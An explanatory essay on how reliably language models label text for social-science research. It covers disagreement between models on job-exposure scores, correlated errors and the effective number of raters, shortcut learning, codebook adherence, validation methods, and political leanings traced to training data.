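Economists often estimate how far AI could affect different jobs by giving a language model a list of the tasks in each occupation and asking, with a fixed rubric, which of them AI could do or speed up. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, repeated the leading version of this method with three models, which index.vn's *Why ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude differ on which jobs are most exposed* identifies as ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with the highest-scoring model as with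 the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. LISER's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, a summary that counts four models, puts the range for "high exposure" at 14% to 51%.

A gap in average scores would do limited harm if one model's scores were a constant multiple of another's. Multiplying every score by 3.6 makes a regression coefficient 3.6 times smaller but doesn't change its sign or statistical significance. Yin and colleagues found that the models' scores differed by more than scale. When they compared employment changes over time for workers with more and less AI exposure, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model supplied the scores. Across counties, the estimate went from significantly negative with one model's scores to slightly positive and insignificant with another's. The insignificant estimate doesn't prove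 that the true effect is positive, or even that it differs from the negative estimate, but a paper using only the first model's scores would report that AI had hurt employment, while one using only the second's would not.

Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, they also object that the method is circular, because it uses the technology under study as the measuring instrument. Adding models doesn't remove that circularity.

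Disagreement between models can also carry information about the items they score. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, had six models score the sentiment of news headlines to predict stock returns. Stocks with more disagreement between models later earned lower returns, especially stocks of firms that disclose little. Pure noise would not predict returns, so a researcher who keeps only the average score may lose useful information.

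Exposure scores are a single case. *Large Language Model Hacking* covers 37 annotation tasks from published social science and 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test with the labels, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels under different prompts and settings. For each hypothesis, the study compares the conclusion drawn from a model's labels with the conclusion drawn from human labels.

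About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with models of 70 billion parameters or more, and about half were wrong with the smallest models. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones. Higher accuracy reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and the risk was no lower for tasks on which people agreed with one another.

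Some of these errors would occur without any language model. The error rate came close to 70% when the p-value was near 0.05, where a second team of human coders might also have reached a different conclusion. The comparison nevertheless treats the first team's conclusion as correct. The 31% figure therefore overstates what a researcher would lose by replacing people with a model, and it describes models from 2025 and earlier. These objections weaken the results on deliberate manipulation less. Someone choosing among the tested models and a handful of paraphrased prompts could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, hide 98.1% of true effects and reverse the sign of 68.3%.

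Prompts accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, but they still offer a lot of room for abuse because a dishonest researcher needs only one favourable result. If each configuration had a 5% chance of a false positive and the chances were independent, 50 configurations would yield at least one false positive 92% of the time. Real configurations are not independent, but many of them give wrong results more than 5% of the time. Readers of the published paper could not see the discarded attempts.

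Developers of AI systems can exploit the same freedom on leaderboards. In Messing's simulation, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale with no improvement in quality. Averaging over eight prompts cut the gain by 12%, while averaging over five prompts and three grading models cut it by 46%. Messing cites a 2025 investigation by Singh and colleagues, which found that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before launch and published only the best score.

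### The effective number of raters

Averaging over models makes results harder to manipulate, but nine models may not provide much more information than one, because their ratings can be correlated. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters who would provide as much information as the correlated ones. The formula for this number comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling.

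Let k raters label the same items, and let each rater's error have variance σ². Suppose the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1 + (k-1)r].$$

If n raters were independent, the variance of their average error would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

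$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

Nine raters count as nine if r = 0 and as one if r = 1. For values in between, the second term in the denominator dominates as the number of raters grows, so n_eff approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At r = 0.5, for example, n_eff stays below 2 even with a million raters.

The formula covers only errors that vary from item to item. If every model overstates the share of policy uncertainty by the same amount, that bias doesn't affect r, and averaging doesn't reduce it. In the essay-scoring audit, for example, all the models were stricter than the trained raters, so their average was also stricter.

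### Nine models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. Kohli used 1,000 pairs from a collection called MNLI, with equal numbers on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot.

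The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine models were therefore worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

independent raters, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. A confidence interval that treated the nine as independent would be about half as wide as it should be.

The errors were concentrated on particular pairs. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority vote would have been right on about 94% if the models had erred at the same rates but independently. On two other datasets, the best model was more accurate than the panel, with 84.2% against 77.7% on SNLI and 91.2% against 88.7% on AlphaNLI.

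Giving more accurate models more weight, or estimating each model's error pattern from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 all left the effective number of independent votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Having the models reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 because they then shared more mistakes.

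Kohli compares the panel with the best single model, which a researcher can't identify without correct labels. The nine models' error rates imply an average accuracy of about 67.5%, so the panel beat a model picked at random by 4.5 points on average. Messing found something similar when three models judged which country each of 50 texts favoured, with the majority view of nine people as the standard. Single combinations of prompt, model and temperature were right 76.3% of the time on average, with a range from 66% to 84%. Averaging over models and temperatures gave 80% accuracy, which beat 73% of the single combinations. Averaging is therefore reasonable when a researcher can't tell which model is best, but a researcher with a validation sample can look for the best model directly.

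People's errors overlapped less than the models' did. On the three collections, Kohli's figures for human labels are 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 effective raters, compared with 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 for the models. The human figures come from drawing ten labels per item from the pooled answers, as though annotators were interchangeable, rather than from following ten actual people. The comparison also favors people because the correct answer is defined as the majority label from the same population. If all nine models apply "contradicts" more broadly than the public does, every resulting difference counts as a shared error. This probably happened to some extent, since wrongly answering "contradiction" made up about half the mistakes on the 51 pairs that every model got wrong. The human advantage is likely to be real but smaller than the raw figures suggest.

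### Ten runs of one model

Averaging repeated runs of one model costs less than averaging nine models, but it adds even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models decide whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times at a temperature of 0.7, under three prompts. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between runs ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten runs carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The correlation was not clearly related to model size.

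The table applies the Kish formula to the two studies. The first row uses a correlation of 0.08, derived from Kohli's human figure for MNLI. The last two rows use the prompt that came with the test.

| Raters | Correlation r | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | Ceiling 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Kohli) | 0.08 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Different models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
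| Runs of Qwen3-1.7B (Zhang and Martinez) | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Runs of Qwen3-8B (Zhang and Martinez) | 0.71 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The tasks differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. How soon each row levels off matters more. Going from five runs to ten adds almost nothing. Someone who treats ten runs as ten independent observations will typically report a standard error about 2.7 times too small.

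The correlation is high because a rerun only draws new random tokens, while the model, its training and the prompt stay the same. The crisis-counter, for instance, would repeat its mistake about the earthquake on all ten runs.

Repeating runs helps somewhat when a model's verdicts vary. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three models three times each on several grading tasks. On comparisons of chatbot conversations, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On checking summaries for factual errors, the majority verdict of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. Turning off sampling made the verdicts consistent but slightly less accurate than those of an average single run.

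Correlated runs also make a model's agreement with itself an unreliable guide to its error rate. The standard statistical method for estimating error rates without human labels assumes that repeated ratings of an item are independent given its true label. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 of Zhang and Martinez's settings because it treated the model's consistency as accuracy.

### Why models make the same mistakes

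Some items are hard for everyone, which could make models' errors overlap even if the models had nothing in common. Kohli allowed for this by comparing items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent models. Many of their shared errors were therefore on items that are hard for models in particular.

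Models from different companies may make similar mistakes because of how they are trained. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the same public web pages, books and code, so their models learn similar associations. If most of the web uses "uncertainty" for any bad economic news, these models may all confuse recession fears with policy uncertainty. Post-training can make models more alike, because developers reward similar kinds of answers and sometimes use one another's models to rate them, as talkie's developers did. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can do this more directly, since the second model can copy the first one's mistakes along with its skills. Developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much each of these contributes.

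Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). By Kohli's account, they found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Using models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same company and averaged 0.39 between two from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell to 1.93.

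Agreement among models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent votes. Kohli's nine models gave a unanimous answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The majority answer was still right more often when the models were unanimous (91%) than on the other pairs (63%).

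Disagreement between labels is more useful, because it helps show which labels are likely to be wrong. In Messing's study of 50 texts, accuracy was much lower on the items where the labels varied most across prompts, models and temperatures (a correlation of −0.68). A researcher with 10,000 articles and a limited budget for human readers could send them the articles on which two or three models disagree. The readers would also need a random sample of the articles on which the models agree, because the models could all miss the tabloid's loosely worded stories about tariffs and label them "EPU=0".

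## Does agreement with human coders show that the right thing is measured?

Most researchers who check a model's labels compare them with labels from human coders. If the two agree on a random sample of articles, the model will probably agree with the coders on similar articles too. But a model can choose the same label as the coders by relying on a feature that only tends to accompany the construct being measured, and the agreement score will not show this.

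### When a shortcut and the construct part

Suppose a model answers "EPU=1" whenever an article sounds alarmed. The codebook, as before, requires economic uncertainty tied to government action. These invented headlines cover every combination of the two features:

| | Alarmed wording | Calm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty tied to government | "Exporters panic as tariff vote nears" (coders 1, model 1) | "Firms hold orders until tariff schedule appears" (coders 1, model 0) |
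| No such tie | "Panic in port city after earthquake" (coders 0, model 1) | "Bakery chain opens two shops" (coders 0, model 0) |

A validation sample of 500 articles might contain 90 like the tariff panic, 380 like the bakery, 20 like the earthquake and 10 like the held orders. The model would then agree with the coders on 94% of the articles and estimate the share at 22%, when the true share is 20%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, would be 0.82, which most researchers would consider very good.

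Suppose the researcher then runs the same model on 500 articles from a month with a major earthquake. There are 150 earthquake stories instead of 20, and 250 of the bakery kind. Agreement drops to 68%, and the estimated share rises to 48%, although the true share is still 20%. The researcher could use the first validation sample to correct the first estimate, but not this one.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed in 2019 that real models can take such shortcuts. They tested models that judged whether one sentence implies another, using pairs in which the sentences shared most of their words but the first did not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs was below 10%, whereas guessing would have given 50%. The models, such as BERT, were far weaker than current ones, but it still works to test a model on items where the shortcut and the construct give different answers.

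### Authority, attraction and grain calibration

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that shortcuts also affect the labelling of theoretical concepts. The main example comes from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority. When one team asked GPT-4 about each foundation separately, the model identified only about 15 of every 100 comments that human coders had marked as authority. When Bulla and colleagues (2025) gave it all the foundations at once, it overused the label, and human coders agreed with only 13 to 19 of every 100 "authority" labels (a precision of 0.13 to 0.19).

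Those results come from separate studies, so the prompt may not be the only difference. But Pita also cites a study that kept the texts fixed. In that study, the model used "authority" 96% more often than the human coders before worked examples were added to the prompt, and 38% less often afterward. Labels for "care" remained stable across all three studies.

Pita concludes that an instrument whose errors change direction with the wording is not measuring authority. That seems right, but an ordinary comparison with human coders would have caught these errors, because agreement was poor. A speed-dating study by Matz and colleagues (2026) better illustrates how agreement can mislead. ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts, and the researchers knew which couples had exchanged contact details. The model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.21 to 0.35, but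 both correlated with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both sets of ratings treated negation as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. A researcher who had only the human ratings would have counted this shared mistake in the model's favour. This is a single study, and exchanging contact details is an imperfect sign of attraction.

Pita's remedy is called grain calibration, where "grain" refers to how finely the researcher divides the construct. For the care foundation, it works like this:

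1. The researcher takes from the theory the conditions that a text must meet. Somebody must be suffering, the suffering must matter morally, and the writer must take a stance on it.
2. The researcher turns each condition into a yes-or-no question, or "clause", that the model can answer from the text.
3. The model answers each clause and quotes the words that support its answer.
4. A stated rule combines the answers. For a concept that is either present or absent, Pita suggests a logistic regression fitted to human labels.
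5. The researcher compares the fitted weights with the theory, rewrites any clause that looks wrong and fits the rule again.

With three clauses, each scored $c = 1$ for yes and 0 for no, the rule is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{care})}{1-P(\text{care})} = b_0 + b_1c_1 + b_2c_2 + b_3c_3.$$

For policy uncertainty, one clause might be that the article describes doubt about the economy, and another that it ties that doubt to a government. If the first had a large weight and the second a weight near zero, the rule would give recession stories and tariff stories the same label. The researcher could see this problem from the weights even if the sample contained few recession stories.

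The weights are harder to interpret than this suggests, because they show only which clause answers predict the human labels. A weight near zero on the government clause could mean that the model answers it badly or that the coders ignored it. Pita accepts that a pattern of disagreement can count against either side unless the researcher has independent grounds for trusting the clauses. The quotations make an answer easier to check, but a model can find a supporting quotation for an answer it reached in some other way.

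Grain calibration is a reasonable proposal, but nobody has yet shown that it works. Pita's paper contains no original data, and a demonstration on moral foundations is still to come. The closest thing to a test is the speed-dating study, where breaking the task into parts roughly doubled the variance that the model's predictions explained.

### Near-perfect agreement between runs

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) compares a model's scores for texts with the writers' own survey answers. The data come from a European Commission public consultation on its plans to regulate AI, in which 348 participants both submitted a text and answered survey questions. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and emphasis on explainable AI.

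Five runs of the model gave almost identical scores, with intraclass correlations of 0.994 to 0.996 (1 would mean identical scores). But the scores' correlations with the participants' own survey answers were only 0.029 for safety, 0.097 for explainability and 0.176 for rights. The model's rights score correlated almost as strongly with the survey answers on explainability as with those on rights.

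Batzdorfer and Santagiustina put the text and survey scores on a common scale and found that the gap between them varied by type of organization. Business associations sounded more worried in their texts than in the survey, by 1.0 on average, while public authorities sounded less worried, by 0.7. The texts and the survey would therefore lead to different conclusions about how worried these groups were relative to each other.

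None of this proves that the model misread the texts. It was prompted to score whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the participant was. A trade association can write pages about safety because it expects the regulator to care, so Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth. When they gave the model examples and prompted it to predict the survey answers, the correlations still ranged only from 0.046 to 0.163. Without human readings of the same texts, it is unclear whether a careful person would have done better. The study also covers only one model and one consultation.

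The low correlations rule out using these scores in place of the survey. The scores may be a good measure of what organisations emphasise in public, but not of how worried they are. The near-perfect agreement between runs does not help a researcher tell which of the two the scores measure.

The baseball surveys described earlier have a similar limit. Hong and colleagues, who work for a text-analysis company, rewrote the prompt to stop the model from penalising small complaints too heavily. The share of predictions within one point of the fan's rating rose from 67% to 69%, but switching to the newer GPT 5.2 cancelled the gain. The content of the comments mattered far more. The better setups came within one point 83% to 86% of the time on clearly positive comments, but only 42% to 44% of the time on comments that mentioned problems such as queues. If the fan's overall verdict isn't in the text,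 human coders can't find it there either, so they might agree closely with the model while both get the rating wrong.

### Errors in the codebook and errors in applying it

A codebook may be incomplete even when the text contains everything a coder needs. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) divide labelling errors into two kinds. A conceptualization error comes from an incomplete definition, which can lead even a perfect annotator to label a case differently than the researcher intended. A scoring error is a mistake in applying a definition that determines the correct label.

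Their example is "protest". ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States, has no minimum size and includes violent protests. A report of angry young people smashing shop windows could get different labels under the two codebooks, and each label would be correct under its own codebook.

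Comparing a model with human coders detects scoring errors but can miss conceptualization errors. Suppose a researcher wants to measure only uncertainty about domestic policy, which appears in 20% of the articles, and another 5% express uncertainty only about a foreign government's policy. If the codebook doesn't mention foreign governments, the coders and the model may all count those articles. They would then agree on every article and report 25% instead of 20%.

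Halterman and Keith used a simulation to show that a more accurate model doesn't fix the bias caused by an incomplete codebook. In their simulated data, a peaceful protest raises an outcome by 1 and a violent event lowers it by 5. The researcher wants to estimate the effect of peaceful protests, but the codebook has no rule about violence, so annotators label both kinds of event as protests. Halterman and Keith applied a standard statistical correction that combined 1,000 expert labels with 10,000 simulated model labels. With a complete codebook, the estimates centred on the true effect. With the incomplete one, they stayed biased, and making the simulated model more accurate only narrowed the range around the wrong value. The correction failed because the expert labels contained the same conceptual mistake. Halterman and Keith chose the large effect of violence themselves, so the simulation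 shows that such bias can survive correction, but not how large it usually is.

A complete codebook helps only if the model follows it. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested this with a codebook for political violence in Pakistan and two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. In one test, they replaced informative labels such as "RIOT" with generic ones such as "LABEL_1". In another, they swapped the labels so that each one appeared with another category's definition. A model that followed the definitions would have done as well as before, but both models did worse.

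Halterman and Keith also added a rule that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into the documents. The models often failed to apply the rule correctly. Mistral also put a passage supporting education spending under welfare, although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category. Halterman and Keith conclude that the models relied partly on the label's ordinary meaning, learned in pretraining. A model that did this when coding for policy uncertainty might count any gloomy economic story, regardless of the codebook's rules about governments.

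Later results are more mixed. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) also swapped definitions between labels and scored the answers against the original labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When GPT-4 judged whether one sentence implies another, the swap lowered its score only from 0.83 to 0.74, so GPT-4 must mostly have ignored the swapped definitions. On posts about mental health, the swap lowered its score from 0.35 to 0.17, which suggests that the definitions mattered more there. GPT-4 declined to answer when given plainly wrong definitions for the sentence task.

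These models are all old now, and newer ones generally follow instructions better. A researcher can easily repeat the tests with a current model, for example by renaming "EPU=1" and "EPU=0" to "A" and "B" and counting how many texts the model classifies differently. If many change, the model was not relying on the definitions alone.

### How good is the human standard?

Human labels can be a poor standard even when the codebook is sound. For 6 of the measurement tasks that Desai and colleagues reviewed, the papers used human labels without reporting how well the coders agreed with one another. Others reported only low or moderate agreement. The coders ranged from subject experts to students and online crowd workers, and many papers didn't say who they were. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language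 models to do such tasks. If that is still true, some comparisons with supposedly human labels compare one model with another.

The usual agreement statistics can also make a model look better than it is. If 95% of posts are inoffensive, a model that always answers "not offensive" agrees with the coders 95% of the time. Small samples make this worse. In the study with human labels for 50 of 68,000 posts, agreement on 45 of the 50 would be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 79% to 96%. In the invented validation sample above, the shortcut and the construct give different labels for 6% of articles, so a sample of 50 would contain about three articles that could show whether the model uses the shortcut.

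How to deal with disagreement between coders depends on its cause. Some of it comes from carelessness, which shows up when the same person labels an article differently a week later. A second reading or another coder will reduce it. Some comes from gaps in the codebook, and a new rule, for example about foreign governments, should make it disappear. Halterman and Keith suggest a demanding test of a codebook's completeness, in which two experts who have only the codebook and don't confer should agree almost perfectly.

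Sometimes coders understand the rule and still have good reasons to differ. If a government postpones a tariff by six months, one reader may think that the uncertainty has eased and another that it will last longer. Forcing such coders to agree, or keeping only the majority label, makes the labels look more reliable but discards information about the article. For these articles, it would be better to record how many coders chose each label and compare the model's output with those counts. Halterman and Keith leave such cases out of their argument because they assume that every text has one correct label under a given codebook.

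### Validation without human labels

Hansen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, thinks human labels are often too unreliable to serve as the standard, and proposes a test that doesn't need them. If a label captures what a passage is about, a model should be able to write similar passages from the label.

In this test, the model first labels a passage y, for example as "negative". It then writes 100 new passages with that label, following a prompt that describes the original's general topic, length and style. An embedding model converts every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two passages is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The test statistic is the average similarity between the original and the N new passages $\hat y_i$:

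$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(y, \hat y_i).$$

To set the threshold for similarity, the researcher repeats the calculation many times with newly written passages in place of the original. The label fails if the original's τ is lower than about 95% of the resulting values. The test can be used only if the model recovers the intended label for at least 90% of its own new passages and passages written for different labels are clearly dissimilar.

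Hansen tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five financial texts. Labels of positive, neutral or negative passed the test for all five. On a five-step scale, the model recovered "mostly negative" from only 5% to 7% of the passages it had written to be mostly negative, which is a good reason not to use that category. The test also rejected the model's wrong answer that an extract from a bank's annual filing discussed investments, but it rejected a correct answer too, that an earnings call discussed technological developments. A label can be true of a passage without describing its main point, which would be a problem for articles that mention policy uncertainty only briefly.

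Using the same model to label the passages and write the new ones risks circularity. Hansen shows that the preconditions detect a model that errs in one direction, for instance by writing positive text whatever the label. They don't detect a model that mislabels texts and makes the matching mistake when it writes, but Hansen considers this very unlikely because the errors would have to cancel exactly.

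A wrong label seems more likely to go undetected when the model has the wrong concept. For example, a model might treat any alarmed economic news as policy uncertainty. It would label an earthquake story "EPU=1" and, when asked for similar stories with that label, write more alarmed earthquake stories. These would resemble the original, get the same label again and differ from the calm stories it writes for "EPU=0", so the wrong label could pass every stage. Hansen defends the method on the grounds that a language model uses the same network for labelling and writing, but that is also a reason to expect the same error in both.

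Hansen's comparison with human labels is inconclusive. It used news sentences that five to eight people had rated from an investor's point of view. When the raters were unanimous, 67% of the model's "positive" labels passed the test if the raters also said "positive", and 60% passed if they said "neutral". When the raters were divided, the figures were 58% and 50%. So labels the raters disagreed with passed almost as often as labels they agreed with, though the 60% figure comes from only five sentences.

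Hansen suggests that the model's labels sometimes reflected financial implications that the human coders had missed. The coders unanimously labelled one sentence "neutral" that reported restructuring costs of about €30 million, while the model labelled it negative. The model's label may well be right, but the pass rates would look much the same if the model labelled too many neutral sentences positive or negative.

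The reconstruction test helps find categories that a model can't apply consistently, and it costs little compared with hiring coders. Checking whether the model has the right concept, however, requires labels that don't depend on the model. The researcher could write a few dozen calm articles about tariffs and alarmed ones about earthquakes, label them according to the codebook, and see whether the model's answers follow tone or topic.

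## How do opinions in the training data reach the output?

A model can pick up political opinions from its training data, just as it can learn to mistake alarmed wording for policy uncertainty. If most of the writing about tariffs in that data describes them as a danger to the economy, the model may label a tariff story "EPU=1" more readily than an equally uncertain story about deregulation.

### How training turns text into opinions

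Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its corpus. Suppose the corpus contains many sentences that begin "Rent control is" and end with a verdict, and 60% of the verdicts are favourable. If the model gives a favourable ending the probability p, its average loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$L(p) = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at p = 0.6. The model will then praise rent control in about six of ten sampled answers. At temperature zero, that modest majority becomes unanimity.

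Corpora rarely repeat a sentence opening often enough to predict the next words by counting what followed it, so the model generalises from passages with similar words, topics and writers. The opinion in the output can therefore change with the prompt. If the prompt is the start of a landlord's letter, the model draws on associations from text by and about landlords, who probably praise rent control less often than other people do.

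It therefore matters whether a corpus has too much of one view or lacks another altogether. A corpus with two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one still contains plenty of conservative writing, which a prompt asking for a conservative view can draw on. But no prompt can recover the views of people who hardly ever write online, so the model has to fill the gap with what others have written about them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questions as members of various demographic groups. The answers tended to resemble what outsiders expected the group to say more than what its members said.

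Post-training then changes the odds. In the textbook version of training on human preferences, the model's odds between answers A and B become

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)} \cdot e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta},$$

where r is the reward for each answer and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If the last factor is 4, the 60% chance of praising rent control rises to 86%. The raters need not have meant to reward a political view. They may have preferred answers that sounded considerate, and considerate answers may have favoured tenants more often. They may also have preferred answers that took no side, in which case post-training would hide an opinion that the model had learned.

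### The political content of open training data

Most developers keep their training data secret, but a few open models allow a direct comparison between corpus and output. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining data are public and barely overlap. They randomly sampled documents from each dataset, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text, leaving 145,000 to 474,000 documents per dataset. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

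| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, post-training on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
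| DPO mix | OLMo 3, post-training on preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Well over 90% of documents in every dataset were neutral. The post-training sets contained less political content than the pretraining sets, but that content leaned much further left. The SFT mix is only 3 gigabytes, compared with about 4 terabytes for Dolma 3, but it is used late in training and directly shapes how the model replies.

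Ceron and colleagues next compared each dataset's stance on eight policy issues, such as expanded social welfare and restrictive migration policy, with that of the model trained on it. A dataset's stance on an issue was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. To measure the models' stances, they asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers per statement across different wordings. The models generally favoured welfare, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics and limits on migration. Across seven model-dataset pairs, the average correlation between the model's stances and the dataset's was 0.88.

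That number is weaker evidence than it seems. Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, so even Falcon 2's 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's 0.66 is not statistically significant, and the other five pairings all involve versions of OLMo 3.

The naming of the issues also contributes to the correlation. Four are named for a left-wing position, such as expanded environmental protection, and four for a position that is usually right-wing, such as migration limits. A left-leaning corpus or model will tend to score high on the first group and low on the second. Much of the correlation could come from this shared leaning.

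The study also cannot show that a model follows its own corpus in particular. The stances of the four pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so OLMo 3 would probably match Falcon 2's corpus almost as well as its own. The datasets were chosen to have little overlap, so shared documents do not explain why they lean the same way, but a shared source might, since all of them draw heavily on public English-language text.

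The corpus measurements also contain errors. On a test set of news articles, the two labelling models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and mistook many of the rest for neutral. On a smaller set of web documents, the figures were 89% and 81%. Because the models missed more of the left-leaning documents, the real imbalance may be larger than the table suggests. False positives could have the opposite effect. The models labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as political, and when more than 90% of documents are neutral, even a much lower error rate could account for a good part of those labelled political. How these false positives divide between left and right is unknown. Ceron and colleagues also ran a check that needs no language model. They counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets and found an imbalance in the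 same direction in the three pretraining datasets where they could apply the check.

The leftward skew of these datasets is fairly well established, though its exact size isn't. This doesn't show that the skew caused the models' stances. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal" and leave experiments that modify the data to future work. The models they studied, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, are also much smaller than the commercial models that many researchers use for annotation.

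### Evidence about causes

Comparing a model before and after post-training comes closer to an experiment, because both versions have the same pretraining. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) made this comparison for seven open-weight models from seven developers. Their scenarios described a clash between two countries, for example one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and their order in the answer options, and limited the main analysis to the 31 scenarios where answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

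Six of the seven base models (the versions with pretraining only) were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most clearly after post-training, from no significant preference about China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training.

The evidence is strong for Qwen but weaker for the general pattern. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's home country, but with so few models that could be chance (p = 0.125 on a simple count). Qwen was also the only one to end up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent concede that base models may hold preferences that forced choices don't reveal. Mistral's base model hardly ever gave either of the permitted answers, so its neutrality is weak evidence that it had no preference.

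Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found that the stances of OLMo 3's base model already correlated with those in its pretraining data at 0.92, and that post-training raised the correlation only slightly. The two results can be reconciled because correlation doesn't measure how strong the stances are. If post-training doubled the strength of every stance, the correlation would stay the same. OLMo 3's base model had weak stances in the same direction as the later versions, and the SFT mix took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. Pretraining may therefore have set the direction of OLMo 3's stances, and post-training their strength. On clashes between countries, the web may offer no consistent view for a model to learn, so a consistent view would have to come from post-training.

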